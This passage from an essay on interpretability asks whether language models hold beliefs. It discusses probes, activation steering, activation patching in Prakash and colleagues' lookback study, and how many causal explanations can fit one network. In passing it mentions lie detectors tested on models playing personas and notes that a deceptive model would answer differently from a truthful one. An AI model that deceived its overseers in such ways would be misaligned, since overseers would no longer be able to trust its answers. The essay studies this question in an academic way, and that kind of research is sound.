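A representation can also be coherent without being about truth. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check online" behave much like truth when a statement is negated, so Burns and colleagues' method, which looks for opposite scores, could measure one of these properties instead. Accuracy cannot rule this out, because researchers can check it only on settled facts, where popular opinion and truth usually agree. They cannot check it on disputed questions, where people would most like to know what a model believes.

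Requiring uniformity, meaning that a model tracks truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But nobody could read its belief about a new subject without first knowing the answer. How uniform a representation looks also depends on the tools used to read it. If a model assesses "A and B" in later layers than it assesses A alone, a probe fixed to one layer will miss this, while a method that read each sentence at the right layer would work for both.

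By these criteria, *Inside-Out* tested accuracy, in the form of ranking. It did not test coherence across related facts or change the activations to test use.

### Changing a state and watching the answer

A probe can read information that the model never uses. The simplest test of use is to change the activations along the probe's direction while the model is working:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is a hidden state, v is the direction that separates true from false, and α sets the size of the change. At the last layer, the effect on a YES or NO answer is easy to calculate. The logit margin there is a weighted sum of activations, m = w·h, so the change turns it into

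m′ = m − α(w·v)

Suppose the margin m is 1.5, w·v is 0.5 and α is 4. The new margin is 1.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer changes from YES to NO. If v is at right angles to w, then w·v is zero and the answer stays the same for any α, even if the probe separates true from false perfectly. A change in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, so researchers have to run the model to measure its effect.

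Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then altered the activations that seemed to represent truth. If the model systematically does worse after such changes, it was probably using those activations to answer. But a large enough change in almost any direction can make a model's answers worse. The evidence would be stronger if random changes of the same size had much less effect, and if shifting a false statement's activations toward those of true statements made the model call it true.

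A belief should also affect more than the answer to "Is this true?" Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper. Tests like this are harder to design than tests of grammar. If researchers edit the word "people" from plural to singular, they know that the model should then prefer "is" to "are". But the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs but give different answers.

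### Beer, coffee and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a more precise intervention to study how models track what characters believe. They ran a model on two related stories and copied some of its activations from one run into the other. Because the model itself produced the copied activations, they are less likely to break the computation than an artificial change would be.

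In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 80 cases that it answered correctly.

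The researchers proposed that the model first labels each character, container and drink as first or second, and attaches the labels of the character and container to the drink. When the question comes, the model would use those labels to find the right drink's label, and only then fetch the word "coffee", rather than carrying the word straight from the story to the answer. They call this a lookback.

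To test the last step, they wrote a second story with the order reversed and new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied activations from this story into the original, one layer at a time, at the last token before the answer.

| Layers copied | Answer in the original story | What the copied state seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A label meaning "the first drink" |
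| After 56 | Tea | The word itself |

Copying from the later layers changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying from the middle layers is more informative because it produced "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The label in the second story pointed to the first drink, which was tea there but is beer in the original story. The proposed mechanism had predicted "beer", whereas a model that carried the word itself would not be expected to give that answer.

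In another experiment, the researchers told the model in one story that a character could observe the other's actions, and in a paired story that the character could not. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility from the first story into the second changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. This worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Copying both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards, as expected if the model has to match a label in the question with one in the visibility sentence.

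This is strong evidence of use, but it is less clear that the state represents belief. No character in these stories believes anything false; each either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so the stories test the distinction between knowledge and ignorance. The prompt also states the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs.

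The labels that tie a character to a container and a drink also look very much like registration. This comparison comes from reading the two literatures together, and the experiment did not test it. A suitable test would use a story in which Carla has filled the cup with coffee and does not know that the cup is also Bob's birthday present. A model that only linked characters to objects would answer that Carla believes Bob's present contains coffee.

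### Whose belief a persona shows

A model that reads about Carla represents her belief, but nobody would conclude that the model shares that belief. Representing a belief is harder to distinguish from holding it when the model itself plays a character. When von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther, some lie detectors tended to rank the false answers above the true ones, perhaps because they were responding to what the character believes.

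A model's activations can contain more than one person's beliefs at once. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which simple probes could decode the beliefs of different agents from a model's activations, and changing those activations substantially affected the model's performance. A probe trained on what is true and one trained on what a character thinks might therefore both succeed on the same text.

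A model playing a character might keep the truth separate from the character's view, as a novelist does. Or the character's view might replace the truth, much as the agent's view seemed to replace the nine-month-olds' own memory. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe gives some support to the first possibility, because it still separated true answers from false ones when both followed the persona instruction, but this shows only that the information was present in the model.

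Researchers could apply the criterion of use by changing the truth direction while the model plays the flat-earther and observing whether anything it writes changes. For instance, it might stop preparing replies to photographs from space, which only someone who expects the evidence to count against a flat earth would need. If nothing changes, the truth would still be readable in the model but would not affect its output. Only the character's belief would guide what the model writes, so calling the unused information the model's real belief would be misleading.

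### Several causal accounts of one network

Interventions rule out many, but not all, of the explanations that probes leave open. One problem is overdetermination, where each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

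| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

If switching off only A changes nothing, a researcher may conclude that the network does not use A. Another researcher may find that A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly and conclude that it is the whole mechanism. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Forcing each unit to 1 while the input is 0 shows that both matter. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations, and backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. If removing a truth direction leaves a model's answers unchanged, the model may still have been using that direction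 along with another one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of this network that could each compute XOR perfectly with the rest removed. On average, what the units in each part computed could be interpreted in about 536 ways.

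They also worked in the other direction, starting with two rival algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A match is perfect when every intervention on a step of the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. Prakash and colleagues use the same standard, under which a perfect score for one algorithm does not exclude another.

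The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This offers some hope for language models, which learn a vast range of tasks, but Méloux and colleagues stress that their toy networks differ drastically from language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

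The way researchers match an algorithm to a network can also make success too easy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that, if the mapping between the two can be arbitrarily complicated, networks with random weights respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts over 80% of the time. Allowing only simple linear mappings prevents this, but assumes that the network stores its information linearly.

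Prakash and colleagues' results are less exposed to this criticism. They got the same effects when they copied whole hidden states, which requires no fitted mapping, and "beer" was a risky prediction. But other accounts also fit. With two characters, "second" and "last" mean the same thing, so the labels might record either. The researchers note that two-character stories cannot show exactly what information the model retrieves when one character watches another. Stories with three or more characters would distinguish some of these possibilities.

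Anyone who only wants to predict or change a model's answers can use whichever account does so reliably. But a claim that the model believes something requires evidence that distinguishes between the rival accounts, because one may involve belief and another only a label for the first drink.

### What infant researchers cannot do

Even with these problems, researchers can run more controlled experiments on language models than on infants. They cannot copy one infant's memory of the toy into another infant and see where the second infant looks. They can change only what infants see and do, as Senju and colleagues did with blindfolds, and that may change other things as well. A researcher who copies one hidden state in a model can hold everything else in it fixed up to that point. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model also starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of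 the last test.

Researchers can also assume more about infants than about language models. Hardly anyone doubts that a two-year-old has beliefs about toys and boxes and acts on them. The dispute is over whether the child also has beliefs about other people's beliefs. With a language model, researchers have to establish both that it has beliefs and what they are about.
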